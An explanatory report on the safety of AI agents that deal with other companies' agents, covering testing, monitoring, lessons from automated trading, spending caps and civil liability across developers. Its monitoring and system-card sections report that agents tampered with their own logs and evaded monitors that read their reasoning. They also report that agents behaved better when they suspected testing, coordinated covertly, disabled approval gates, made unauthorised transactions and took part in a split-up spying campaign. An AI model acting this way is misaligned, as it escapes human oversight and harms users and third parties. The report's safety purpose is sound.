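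Staged release, where a developer starts with a few customers and adds more if nothing goes wrong, exposes an agent to partners nobody thought to simulate. But it is bad at catching failures that appear only once enough customers use the agent. Suppose X's agent is the one that orders 40 extra doses in a shortage. With 24 hospitals using it, the wholesaler still has 40 doses left for the hospital that needs 20. When a 25th joins, the wholesaler has none left. Every earlier stage would have looked safe, so a developer should simulate a much larger number of customers before each expansion.

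After release, the developer can monitor what its agents do. OpenAI now runs automatic checks for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. But according to Anderson, current monitoring generally examines one agent at a time, which fails when someone divides a harmful job into harmless-looking parts. In 2025, a hacking group used Claude to split up a spying campaign this way and gave the parts to other Claude agents.

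The agents may also tamper with the records of what they did. METR found that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and had built working methods for doing some of these things. A developer should therefore keep its logs where the agents cannot reach them. Anderson also recommends monitoring with a different model, ideally from another family, because a copy of the agent's own model may go wrong in the same circumstances.

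### What developers publish

On August 26, 2026, Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote that the only multi-agent tests in developers' system cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic ones in Anthropic's July card for Claude Opus 5. Those basic tests measured how well agents get things done together, not whether they do so safely.

OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra eight days later, with a new section on unintended communication between agents. In one test, the researchers gave an agent a browsing task and left a simulated message board where the agent could find it. The messages encouraged the agent to disclose private information, promise favours or approve access it had no right to give. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed its instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed its instructions.

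OpenAI also studied how the models reasoned during very difficult hacking exercises like those that led to the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents, and whether it could contact them, in 43% of a sample of runs. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2%.

These safety tests are useful and show a real improvement between two models, but they are narrow. The message board held fixed text, so no group of agents could develop around it. OpenAI adds that it did not measure agents working for the same user in its coding product, although its staff had noticed such agents contacting one another. Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In simulated coding work, Astra's reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

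OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. It has a section titled "Don't Help Peer", which suggests that OpenAI is still adding tests of how its models treat other agents. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A good result in a simulated group is therefore weaker evidence than it was a year ago, and developers have more reason to compare it with behavior in real use.

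### Why rivals hesitate to test together

Anyone can buy access to public models and test them together in a simulation. But developers need one another's help to test unreleased models, or complete agents with their private instructions and tools, and they have reasons to hold back. A joint test could reveal what an unreleased model can do. A rival could also save the model's answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2. If the agents fail together, the companies may disagree about whose agent was at fault, and a company that publishes the result may look worse than those that never tested. They also worry about competition law.

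These reasons do not rule out all cooperation. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. The aim was to find weaknesses each company had missed in its own models, not to learn how their agents would deal with one another. Still, the exercise shows that direct competitors can agree on access and publication.

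A neutral host would make joint tests easier. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested both Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra. It could run agents from both companies in one closed environment and tell each company only what its own agent did wrong. A single host could also cover every pairing of twenty developers' agents with 190 tests, whereas the developers would run 380 if each tested its agent with the other nineteen.

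The environment would have to be properly closed. According to Anderson, the institute found that copies of Mythos 5 in separate test runs had coordinated through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created.

The operator of a marketplace for agents is in a better position than a government institute to require testing, because it can refuse entry to an agent that has not passed. Large buyers have some of this power too. For example, a group of hospitals could require X to test its purchasing agent with the logistics agents the hospitals use most. But nobody can require testing of every agent that finds a partner through a public directory.

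### Two failures in automated trading

In financial markets, programs from competing firms have reacted to one another for decades. On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already falling when a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report of the two US market regulators, the program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

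High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began passing them rapidly back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster. The contracts lost more than 5% of their value in four and a half minutes, and at one stage the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down almost 1,000 points.

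An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover. In the stock market, more than 20,000 trades had taken place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent a share and some at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them. People still dispute the full cause of this "flash crash". Navinder Sarao, a British trader who had placed large orders that day without intending to complete them, later pleaded guilty to market manipulation.

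According to the regulators, the flash crash resulted from how the selling program interacted with the rest of the market. The program followed its rule, and trading volume rose in response to its sales. A test that replayed an ordinary day's trading would not have shown this response, but a simulated market with other programs in it might have.

The trading failure of August 1, 2012 began inside one firm, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares. Knight had installed new software on only seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, a setting meant for the new software switched on an old function that Knight had not used for years. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

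The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight's systems had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight could hardly have tested for every possible mistake on every server, but an enforced limit would have contained this one whatever its cause.

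### What the trading rules require

The SEC had already adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010. It covers brokers that have access to an exchange or provide it to customers. They must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier ones. The broker must generally control these checks, so a customer cannot switch them off. The broker must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they meet the rule. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule.

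EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, is more detailed. Before using a trading algorithm or substantially updating it, an investment firm must test that it behaves as intended, does not contribute to disorderly trading, and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm must test away from the live market and confirm that its system works correctly with the exchange's. It must then release the algorithm with preset limits, such as caps on the number of orders and the size of its positions.

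Once the algorithm is trading, the firm must check each order before sending it, against limits that include a permitted price range, a maximum value and a maximum number of messages. If the algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated person turns it back on. Real-time alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. The firm also needs a kill function that can immediately cancel its unexecuted orders at every exchange. It must know which algorithm and trader or client each order came from.

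Every year the firm reviews its algorithms and controls. As part of the review, it runs a stress test with twice as many messages as in its busiest period of the previous six months. The regulation combines a reasonable amount of testing with limits that work even if the tests missed something, and it does not require the firm to test its algorithm with every competitor's.

### What carries over to AI agents

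Much of this could apply to X with little change. X could test the agent in a closed environment, start with low order limits, keep those limits in software that the agent cannot alter, and record which version of the agent placed each order. A yearly review would be too slow, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 in November. It would be better to follow the EU requirement to test again after every substantial update, which for an agent should include a new underlying model.

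Other parts depend on the exchange having one operator, which can see every order and stop trading for everyone, as the futures exchange did in 2010. The operator of an agent marketplace could have similar powers, but nobody can pause all the agents that meet through the open internet. An exchange's operator also knows its members and can expel them, while a developer whose agent causes trouble may return under another name.

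Trading messages have a standard form, so a program can easily reject an order for more than $1 million. It is much harder to write a rule for a request like "arrange delivery as usual" from one agent to another. Markets also have prices, which give a quick if imperfect sign of trouble, whereas no number changed when Y's agent dropped the margin of error.

A kill function is also harder to build for agents. A trading firm knows which exchanges hold its unexecuted orders, but X's agent may have given work to Y's agent, which gave part of it to Z's. The A2A protocol lets one agent ask another to cancel a task, but doesn't guarantee that the other agent can do so. Stopping may also cause harm. If X's system cancelled a late delivery with the lorry already halfway there, the hospital would get no medicine at all. A kill function for agents should therefore immediately prevent new commitments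 and give a person a list of existing ones to continue or cancel.

### Limits on individual agents

Developers can limit an agent in several ways. A spending cap limits how much it can spend on one purchase or in one day. A rate limit restricts how many actions it can take in a given time. An approval gate makes it wait for a person's consent before certain actions. Developers can also design the agent to prefer reversible actions, such as saving an email as a draft or reserving an item before buying it.

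OpenAI gave its models office tasks designed to tempt them into mistakes, with and without a policy that told them when to ask for the user's approval before acting. The table gives OpenAI's figures for the percentage of tests with each result.

| Model | Any misaligned outcome, no policy | Any misaligned outcome, with policy | Unauthorised transaction, no policy | Unauthorised transaction, with policy |
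|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 | 33.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 7.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

The policy helped the older models a great deal and Astra only a little, because Astra made far fewer mistakes without it. Even with the policy, Astra carried out unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of these difficult tests. The policy is an instruction, so a model can misread or ignore it. In a simulation of OpenAI's own coding work, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission and turned off the requirement to approve each action. This kind of gate should be built into the surrounding software, where the agent cannot remove it.

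People also approve things without reading them. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. According to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the bank's automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it outright. The trader dismissed a pop-up warning without having to read all of it, so the warning did very little. A trading algorithm then sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Reid and colleagues warn of a similar problem with AI agents, which can act faster than anyone can properly review their actions.

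None of these limits prevents harm caused by many small actions. Even if all fifty purchasing agents had been capped at 40 doses each, the wholesaler would still have run out. Reservations could make things worse, because the first 25 agents to reserve 40 doses each would tie up the whole stock, even if some later cancelled. The remedy is still for the wholesaler to limit purchases.

### Whether the limits cost more than they save

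Many users would say that such limits defeat the purpose of having an agent. Suppose a hospital's agent places 200 orders a day and someone spends two minutes approving each one. That takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, which at $30 an hour costs $200 a day. If one order in 500 contains a mistake and the average mistake costs $200, catching every mistake saves only $80 a day, so the hospital would be better off accepting them. Delays can also do harm, for instance when an urgent order waits overnight for a manager's approval.

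The calculation is correct, and it is a reason not to require approval for everything. But having a person approve only the ten largest orders takes 20 minutes and costs $10. If those orders account for half the losses, approval saves $40 and leaves the hospital $30 better off. Reid and colleagues found a similar trade-off in industry, where companies that give agents narrow tasks gain control but lose some of the agents' flexibility in solving problems.

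A high spending cap causes even less disruption. If the hospital normally spends $20,000 a day, a cap of $100,000 will rarely block legitimate orders, but it will stop an agent that has started ordering in a loop. X should set such a cap by default and give the hospital a quick way to raise it in an emergency. The company that trained the model cannot choose the figure, since it does not know what the hospital buys.

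The objection also considers only harm to the user. If the hospital's agent orders the same medicine five times, the hospital can return the surplus, but another hospital may have gone without it in the meantime. The hospital should be free to raise its own spending cap, but X has good reason not to let it turn off the check for duplicate orders, because the patients who would suffer are at other hospitals.

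## Civil liability when several developers contribute to one harm

The patient in the late-medicine case is already ill, so better testing would come too late to help them. A compensation claim can be based on negligence (carelessness) or product liability (defects in a product). Neither requires a contract between the patient and the developer.

Courts developed most of the American rules in cases about guns, drugs and machinery. How they apply to developers whose agents connected through a public directory is largely a matter of scholarly argument, so the results below for X, Y and Z are predictions.

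### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the patient has to show that a developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury.

American law generally imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) starts from this rule. X sold its agent to hospitals, so the risk to patients was obvious. Y offered to arrange deliveries for any agent that requested them, and some deliveries are bound to be urgent. Z is a harder case because a court might doubt that an ordinary forecast creates a risk of injury. If the patient had lost only money, the duty would be much harder to establish, since courts are reluctant to let strangers sue in negligence for purely financial losses. This reluctance excludes many of the harms agents do to one another's users, such as a bad price.

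To decide whether a defendant fell short, judges often use a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is required if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Suppose that one in 100,000 of Y's deliveries would lead to a $1 million injury if its agent dropped the margin of error. The expected loss is $10 per delivery, and passing on the margin costs a fraction of a cent, so Y fell short. If two days of slack cost X's customers $15 per order and the risk is the same, X need not add slack to every order. But if the risk is one in 1,000 for medicines that are about to run out, the expected loss is $1,000, and X should add slack to those orders. Z stated its margin, so it probably did enough.

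Y could still be liable even if most developers drop margins of error, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court held the owner liable even though few tugs carried radios.

The hospital owed the patient a duty too, and it may be the easiest party to sue. It knows what its own agent ordered, and someone there arguably should have noticed that the delivery of a vital medicine was due on the day the stock ran out.

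### Causation and the acts of other agents

All three agents contributed to the delay, but the patient has to show that a developer's carelessness made a difference. Y's failure to send the margin made a difference only if X's agent would have rejected the offer after seeing it. Suppose instead that X had carelessly built an agent that ignores margins. Each company could then use the other's fault as a defence. Y could argue that sending the margin would have been pointless, and X could argue that its agent never received one to ignore.

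When two people carelessly start fires and either fire alone would have burned down the house, courts reject each person's argument that the house would have burned down anyway. The law on pairs of omissions is less clear. In a standard puzzle, a garage fails to repair a car's brakes and the driver never presses them.

A developer may also argue that another agent's act broke the chain of causation. This argument generally fails if the risk of such an act is part of what made the developer's conduct careless. Dropping a margin of error is risky because the next agent may treat the date as firm, so Y cannot avoid liability by arguing that X's agent did so. Y would have a better defence if a hacker had changed its message from Sunday to Friday, unless Y had left its messages open to a well-known attack.

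Mukherjee and Chang apply the same reasoning to a hypothetical agent, CreatorBot. A user asks it for a market report, and it launches a second agent that copies copyrighted material. They argue that if the developer rewarded fast data collection and installed a weak filter, the copying is the very risk the developer created, so it does not break the chain of causation. But in this example, a single developer supplied CreatorBot and let it launch the second agent. When the agents come from unrelated developers, the court also has to decide what each developer could have foreseen about the other's product.

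### Product liability

Gabison and Xian list three kinds of product defect in American law. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, and a warning defect if its instructions are inadequate. The maker is strictly liable for a manufacturing defect, however careful it was. For a design defect, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to asking whether the maker was careless.

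The three agents met their specifications, so none had a manufacturing defect in the usual sense. Y's agent probably had a design defect, since a safer design would have passed the margin along. X could have designed its agent to ask whether a date was firm. X could also have warned the hospital that delivery dates from other companies' agents might be estimates, though a warning is a poor substitute for a design change that costs almost nothing.

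Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. Under this approach, if Z had trained its forecasting agent on data with no weekend deliveries, Z would be liable no matter how careful it had been. The approach would not help the patient in the original case, where the forecast was within its stated margin.

But the patient would first have to persuade a court that the agents are products. Gabison and Xian expect courts to see AI agents as more like services as the agents become more autonomous, which would move claims back towards negligence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court refused to dismiss claims against the maker of a chatbot, but it did not find the company liable. According to Mukherjee and Chang, the court focused on design features such as the lack of age checks.

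### Components that an agent chooses while working

Under the component parts rule, the maker of a sound component is generally not liable when someone else builds it into a dangerous product. The maker is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in the integration that made the product defective. The company that assembles the product is liable for the whole.

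The rule works reasonably well for Y, which built a delivery service that relies on forecasts, and for Z, which supplied a sound forecast. The rule would also protect the company that trained the model inside X's agent, provided the model was sound. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees model developers as the main remaining gap in liability for AI agents.

The rule is much harder to apply to X and Y. Srinivasan points out that the rule assumes someone fixed the list of components in advance, whereas X's agent picked Y's while working. A court would have to decide whether X had "assembled" a product that nobody at X had seen.

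Y's agent may not be a component, just as a taxi is not part of the phone that ordered it. The closest precedents would then be about separate products that people use together. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court held that makers of pumps and valves were not liable for asbestos in other companies' parts, because their own products had not contributed substantially to the harm and they had not participated substantially in creating the dangerous combination. But in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime case, the US Supreme Court required a maker to warn users when its product needs a part that it knows is likely to make the whole dangerous, and users are unlikely to realise the danger. X's position is closer to *DeVries* because its agent cannot deliver anything without a partner.

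A court could avoid deciding whether Y's agent counts as part of X's product by looking only at what X made. X wrote the rule its agent uses to choose a partner and accept an offer. If that rule is unreasonably unsafe, X's product is defective either way.

### Authority that passes through several agents

An employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, but a client is generally not liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. Courts distinguish employees from contractors mainly by how much control the hiring party had over the way the work was done.

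These rules apply only when a person did something wrong, and an AI agent is not a legal person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the hospital is liable only for its own carelessness in using the purchasing agent.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, prefers the comparison with contractors. Yao argues that a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent resembles a contractor's client, so liability should usually fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. Yao argues that a general request for access should not count as authority for such a large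 payment.

When an authorised human agent appoints a subagent, the first agent is usually liable to the principal for the subagent's work. The purchasing agent cannot be held liable, so a person or company would have to take its place. That could be the hospital, for which the agent was acting, or X, which wrote the rule for choosing partners. The hospital authorised its agent to find a carrier, but Y runs its own business and appears to be an independent contractor, so neither the hospital nor X would normally be liable for Y's mistakes.

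The hospital could still be liable for its own carelessness. Gabison and Xian suggest extending to software two doctrines that courts apply to human workers. A poor choice of the original agent would be negligent selection, and a failure to watch which agents it then picks would be negligent supervision. They would expect more supervision of an agent that designs a library and orders the materials than of one that books a holiday. By the same reasoning, a hospital should supervise orders for vital medicines more closely than orders for stationery.

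### Who pays when one developer cannot

Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million, made up of $600,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and $400,000 for pain and suffering. A jury assigns 60% of the fault to Y and 30% to X. It assigns 10% to Z, because in this version Z's agent put the margin in a field that other agents rarely read. (To keep the figures simple, the hospital is not at fault.)

Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from any one of the three. If X pays, it can then recover $600,000 from Y and $100,000 from Z. Under proportionate fault, each developer owes the patient only its own share. Under a ballot measure passed in 1986, California applies joint and several liability to financial losses such as medical bills and proportionate fault to pain and suffering.

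If all three can pay, these rules give the same final result. The table shows what happens if Y is insolvent, assuming that X and Z split any extra burden in proportion to their fault.

| Rule | X pays | Z pays | Patient bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $750,000 | $250,000 | $0 |
| California's combination | $570,000 | $190,000 | $240,000 |
| Proportionate fault | $300,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |

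Joint and several liability spares a patient who was not at fault from bearing the share that one company could not pay, though it may seem unfair to Z, which pays a quarter of the loss for a tenth of the fault. X and Z also had some chance to avoid dealing with that company, whereas the patient had none.

The result is similar if nobody can identify Z. Joint and several liability lets the patient collect everything from X and Y. Under proportionate fault, X and Y have a reason to blame Z, and many states let a jury assign Z a share of the fault, in which case the patient would lose $100,000. A court can limit this tactic by making X and Y prove that Z was at fault. Y would struggle to do that if it had kept no record of where the forecast came from.

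Gabison and Xian think that courts will often prefer joint and several liability for systems that combine several providers' agents, because each provider's contribution is hard to estimate. They advise providers to agree on their shares of liability by contract. X, Y and Z would need to do this through standard terms that their agents accept at each handoff, since nobody at the companies negotiates.

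### When nobody can tell whose agent caused the harm

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit his eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that his shot had not caused the injury, a rule called alternative liability.

*Summers* does not apply to the original late-medicine case, because all three agents contributed to the harm. Suppose instead that Y's agent had asked both Z and a rival, W, for a forecast. Both carelessly sent a date without a margin, and Y's log recorded the date the agent used but not who sent it. The patient could then rely on *Summers* against Z and W, and each would be liable for the whole loss unless it could show that Y had used the other's forecast. If only one had left out the margin, *Summers* would not apply, because the rule requires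 every defendant to have been careless.

Market-share liability deals with larger groups. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman sued over DES, a drug that doctors had prescribed to her mother to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and she could not identify the one that supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the drug her mother took.

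Suppose twenty companies sell forecasting agents with the same flaw, and nobody knows which one Y's agent consulted. If Z has 30% of the market, it would pay $300,000 of the $1 million. If the patient can find only companies that together hold 80% of the market, those companies would pay at most $800,000, because California does not make them cover the missing share.

*Sindell* is a poor fit for most agents. The DES makers sold essentially the same drug, so their products were about equally dangerous. Forecasting agents can behave very differently even when they run on the same model, because their instructions and data differ. Courts have also rarely applied market-share liability to products other than DES. If the flaw came from a model that all twenty companies used, the patient would do better to sue the model's developer.

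A patient who does not know what went wrong may get more help from *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the California Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain the injury. Gabison and Xian similarly suggest that a court might infer carelessness from the harm itself when a multi-agent system is too opaque to examine. But Ybarra's doctors and nurses had all looked after him, while X, Y and Z never dealt with the patient, so a court might not extend the rule to them.

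### What AB 316 settles in California

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by AB 316, has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The bill was mainly preventive. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) mentions no defendant who had won with this argument, but it describes Air Canada's failed attempt to use it. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about $812.

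Business groups worried that the bill would exclude all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. The final text lets defendants contest causation and foreseeability and present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

So X could not defend itself by saying that its agent chose Y on its own. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen an agent reporting an estimate as a firm date. That defense depends on what X could have known, so a published account of a similar failure could defeat it.

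X could also blame Y, but would probably have to show that Y's staff were careless in building or running the logistics agent, because the agent itself is not a person or, on the most natural reading, an entity.

It is less clear whether X could say that *Y's* agent acted autonomously. AB 316 bars that defence for AI that the defendant developed, modified or used. X did not develop or modify Y's agent, but it is arguable whether X, the hospital or both used it. Each company plainly loses the defence for its own agent, so the uncertainty is limited to the other agents that its agent brings in. This is narrower than Srinivasan's objection that AB 316 does not specify which company loses the defence when three companies' systems interact.

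AB 316 also does not change the ordinary rules for dividing the loss. It creates no new duty of care, and the patient still has to prove negligence or a defect.

### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals more directly with connected software. It counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. The patient would qualify, but the hospital could not recover the cost of a replacement delivery, nor could a shopper recover the extra money paid because pricing agents had colluded.

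A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products likely to be used with it, including any connected to it. These provisions suit agents well. Y advertised its agent to other agents, so it should have expected one of them to act on the dates its agent reported.

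The directive may also make X liable for a defect in Y's agent. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component connected to its product if the connection was within the manufacturer's control, which includes authorising or consenting to it. X designed its agent to find and connect to partners, so it arguably authorised this connection. Components include digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. X could reply that its agent needed a logistics service, but not Y's in particular. No court has decided the point, because the new rules apply only to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026.

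Z has two defences. Its forecast was accurate within the margin it gave, so its agent may not have been defective. Even if the agent counts as a defective component, Z is not liable if the defect is attributable to the design of the product that used the agent.

The patient would normally have to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but several provisions make this easier:

- If the patient presents a plausible case, the court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that its product was defective.
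- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

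The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. The incentive to keep records also has a weakness, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence that a developer has. A company that never logged the forecast has nothing to hand over. The patient could then rely on the rule for excessive difficulty, but the lack of a log does not by itself count against the company.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can collect full compensation from any one of them. A company cannot reduce what it owes by showing that a third party also contributed. After paying, it can try to recover money from the others under national law. A small software company can protect itself from such a claim through a contract with the manufacturer that uses its software, but Z has no contract with Y. If every liable company is insolvent, member states may compensate victims through a special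 fund but do not have to.

If Z was unknown, the three-year limit for suing it would not start until the patient knew, or reasonably should have known, who it was. A separate limit usually ends all claims ten years after the product went on the market. When no manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU can be identified, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. The same rule can apply to online platforms where consumers buy from traders, but probably not to a directory that a hospital's agent consults.

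The directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by December 9, 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had completed theirs. In September 2026, Baird (2026) counted twelve more countries with draft laws. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were furthest along and expected to adopt theirs that autumn. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had not yet published drafts. Patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on older national law for a while. Covington (2025) reports meaningful differences between the early national laws and bills, mainly where the directive gives countries a choice. One such choice is whether developers can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

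### Whether existing law is enough

Herbosch argues that AI agents differ less from other products than people claim, and that existing law needs only targeted changes to deal with them. Courts already deal with uncertain causation in medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with proper treatment. The patient in the late-medicine case could face the same problem, since they might have become seriously ill even if the medicine had arrived on time.

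This is persuasive for a single agent. For several agents, existing law can still reach a result, but it gives companies only a weak reason to keep records. If Y has no log of Z's forecast, the patient may be unable to prove that a margin ever existed. The threat of negligence claims encourages each developer to take care, but a company will take less care if it expects that strangers can't trace a harm to it. Uncertainty about who pays also makes it risky to connect with unfamiliar agents.

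### Making the orchestrator's developer pay first

One of Srinivasan's suggestions is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a related conclusion without relying on legal precedent. Burgess argues that whoever receives a service decides whether to accept it and can arrange a backup, so responsibility moves towards the recipient. On this view, Y was responsible for how it used Z's forecast, and X's agent was responsible for accepting Y's date. But Burgess assigns ultimate responsibility to the agent's owner, who here could be the hospital rather than X.

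A presumption against X would give the patient an obvious company to sue. It would also encourage X to choose partners carefully and keep records that could rebut the presumption. But Gabison and Xian warn that making only the orchestrator liable gives the developers of the other agents no incentive to improve. X would need a right to recover from Y, and enough evidence to use it. X might also limit its agent to a few large, well-known partners, which would make it hard for a new logistics company to find customers.

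The late-medicine case also has two orchestrators, since X's agent delegated to Y's and Y's agent then relied on Z's. A law would have to specify whether X is responsible for the whole chain or only for Y's agent. If X were responsible to the patient for the whole chain, and Y were responsible to X for its own part, the patient would not have to trace the chain.

### A standard for agent design

Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that would require an agent to get confirmation before high-risk actions, show how uncertain its recommendations are, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A court could check for these features without judging whether each of the agent's decisions was reasonable.

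Y's agent would fail the uncertainty requirement if courts applied it to information given to other agents as well as to people. X's agent might fail the confirmation requirement because it accepted a delivery with no time to spare when a patient needed the medicine. Neither agent abandoned its task. Yao would make the developer of an agent that did so strictly liable, treating the agent like an employee who leaves work to run a personal errand.

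Yao's proposal gives developers the strongest incentive to keep records. A court would treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design, and could require whoever controlled the logging to disprove the claim. Y would gain nothing by failing to record Z's forecast. The standard could also help agents work together, because a developer could rely on a stranger's agent to state its uncertainty.

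Yao focuses mainly on the relationship between one user and one agent, however, and acknowledges that evidence will become more complicated when agents delegate to one another. Yao has also not tested the standard against court decisions.

### Graphs that trace culpability

Mukherjee and Chang propose drawing a graph of the people, companies and AI agents involved. An arrow might represent a user's instruction or a developer's design choice, and the court would give it a heavy, moderate or light weight. The weight depends on the agent's goals, what it could predict, and its safeguards, all of which serve as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would use the graph to assess fault, but causation and damages would still need separate proof.

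In the late-medicine case, the arrow from Y to its agent would probably be heavy, because passing on the margin was so easy. X's would be moderate and Z's light. The graph could help a jury follow the case, but it does not turn the weights into percentages, and two experts could draw the same graph and disagree about the weights.

The graph has a mixed effect on record-keeping. In the CreatorBot example, the agent's log contains a warning of probable copyright infringement, which becomes strong evidence against the developer. A cautious developer would respond to such warnings, but a cynical one might build an agent that does not record them. The graph would work better if courts also adopted Yao's rule about missing logs.

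### Strict liability and insurance

Some scholars would make developers or deployers strictly liable and require them to carry insurance. The patient would not have to prove that anyone was careless, and could be paid even if Y was insolvent. If Z was unknown, a compensation fund could cover its share. Gabison and Xian add that if multi-agent systems harm third parties too often, courts might treat their use as an unusually risky activity and impose strict liability themselves.

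This would protect the patient best, but whether it makes developers more careful depends on the insurers. If every developer pays the same premium, Y saves nothing by passing on the margin. Yao suggests lower premiums for agents with good safeguards and logs. Insurers could also charge more for agents that deal with strangers, or refuse to cover them, which would again favour large companies. Yao notes that insurers already sell AI liability cover, including a product for small businesses that HSB launched in March 2026.

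Correlated failure is a particular problem for insurance, which works best when claims are independent. If thousands of purchasing agents run on one model and make the same mistake on the same day, an insurer that covers many of them may be unable to pay all the claims. To limit that risk, it would need to know which models its customers use and limit how much of its business depends on any one of them.

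Some agents may have no insured owner. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard, modeled on medieval English animal law, to classify AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held responsible for them. Owners would be responsible for their systems as they are for dogs, while dangerous systems with no accountable owner would be like wolves, which medieval communities tried to eliminate. Treating those systems like wolves would not compensate anyone, but the proposal is a reason for a directory to exclude agents that nobody is responsible for.

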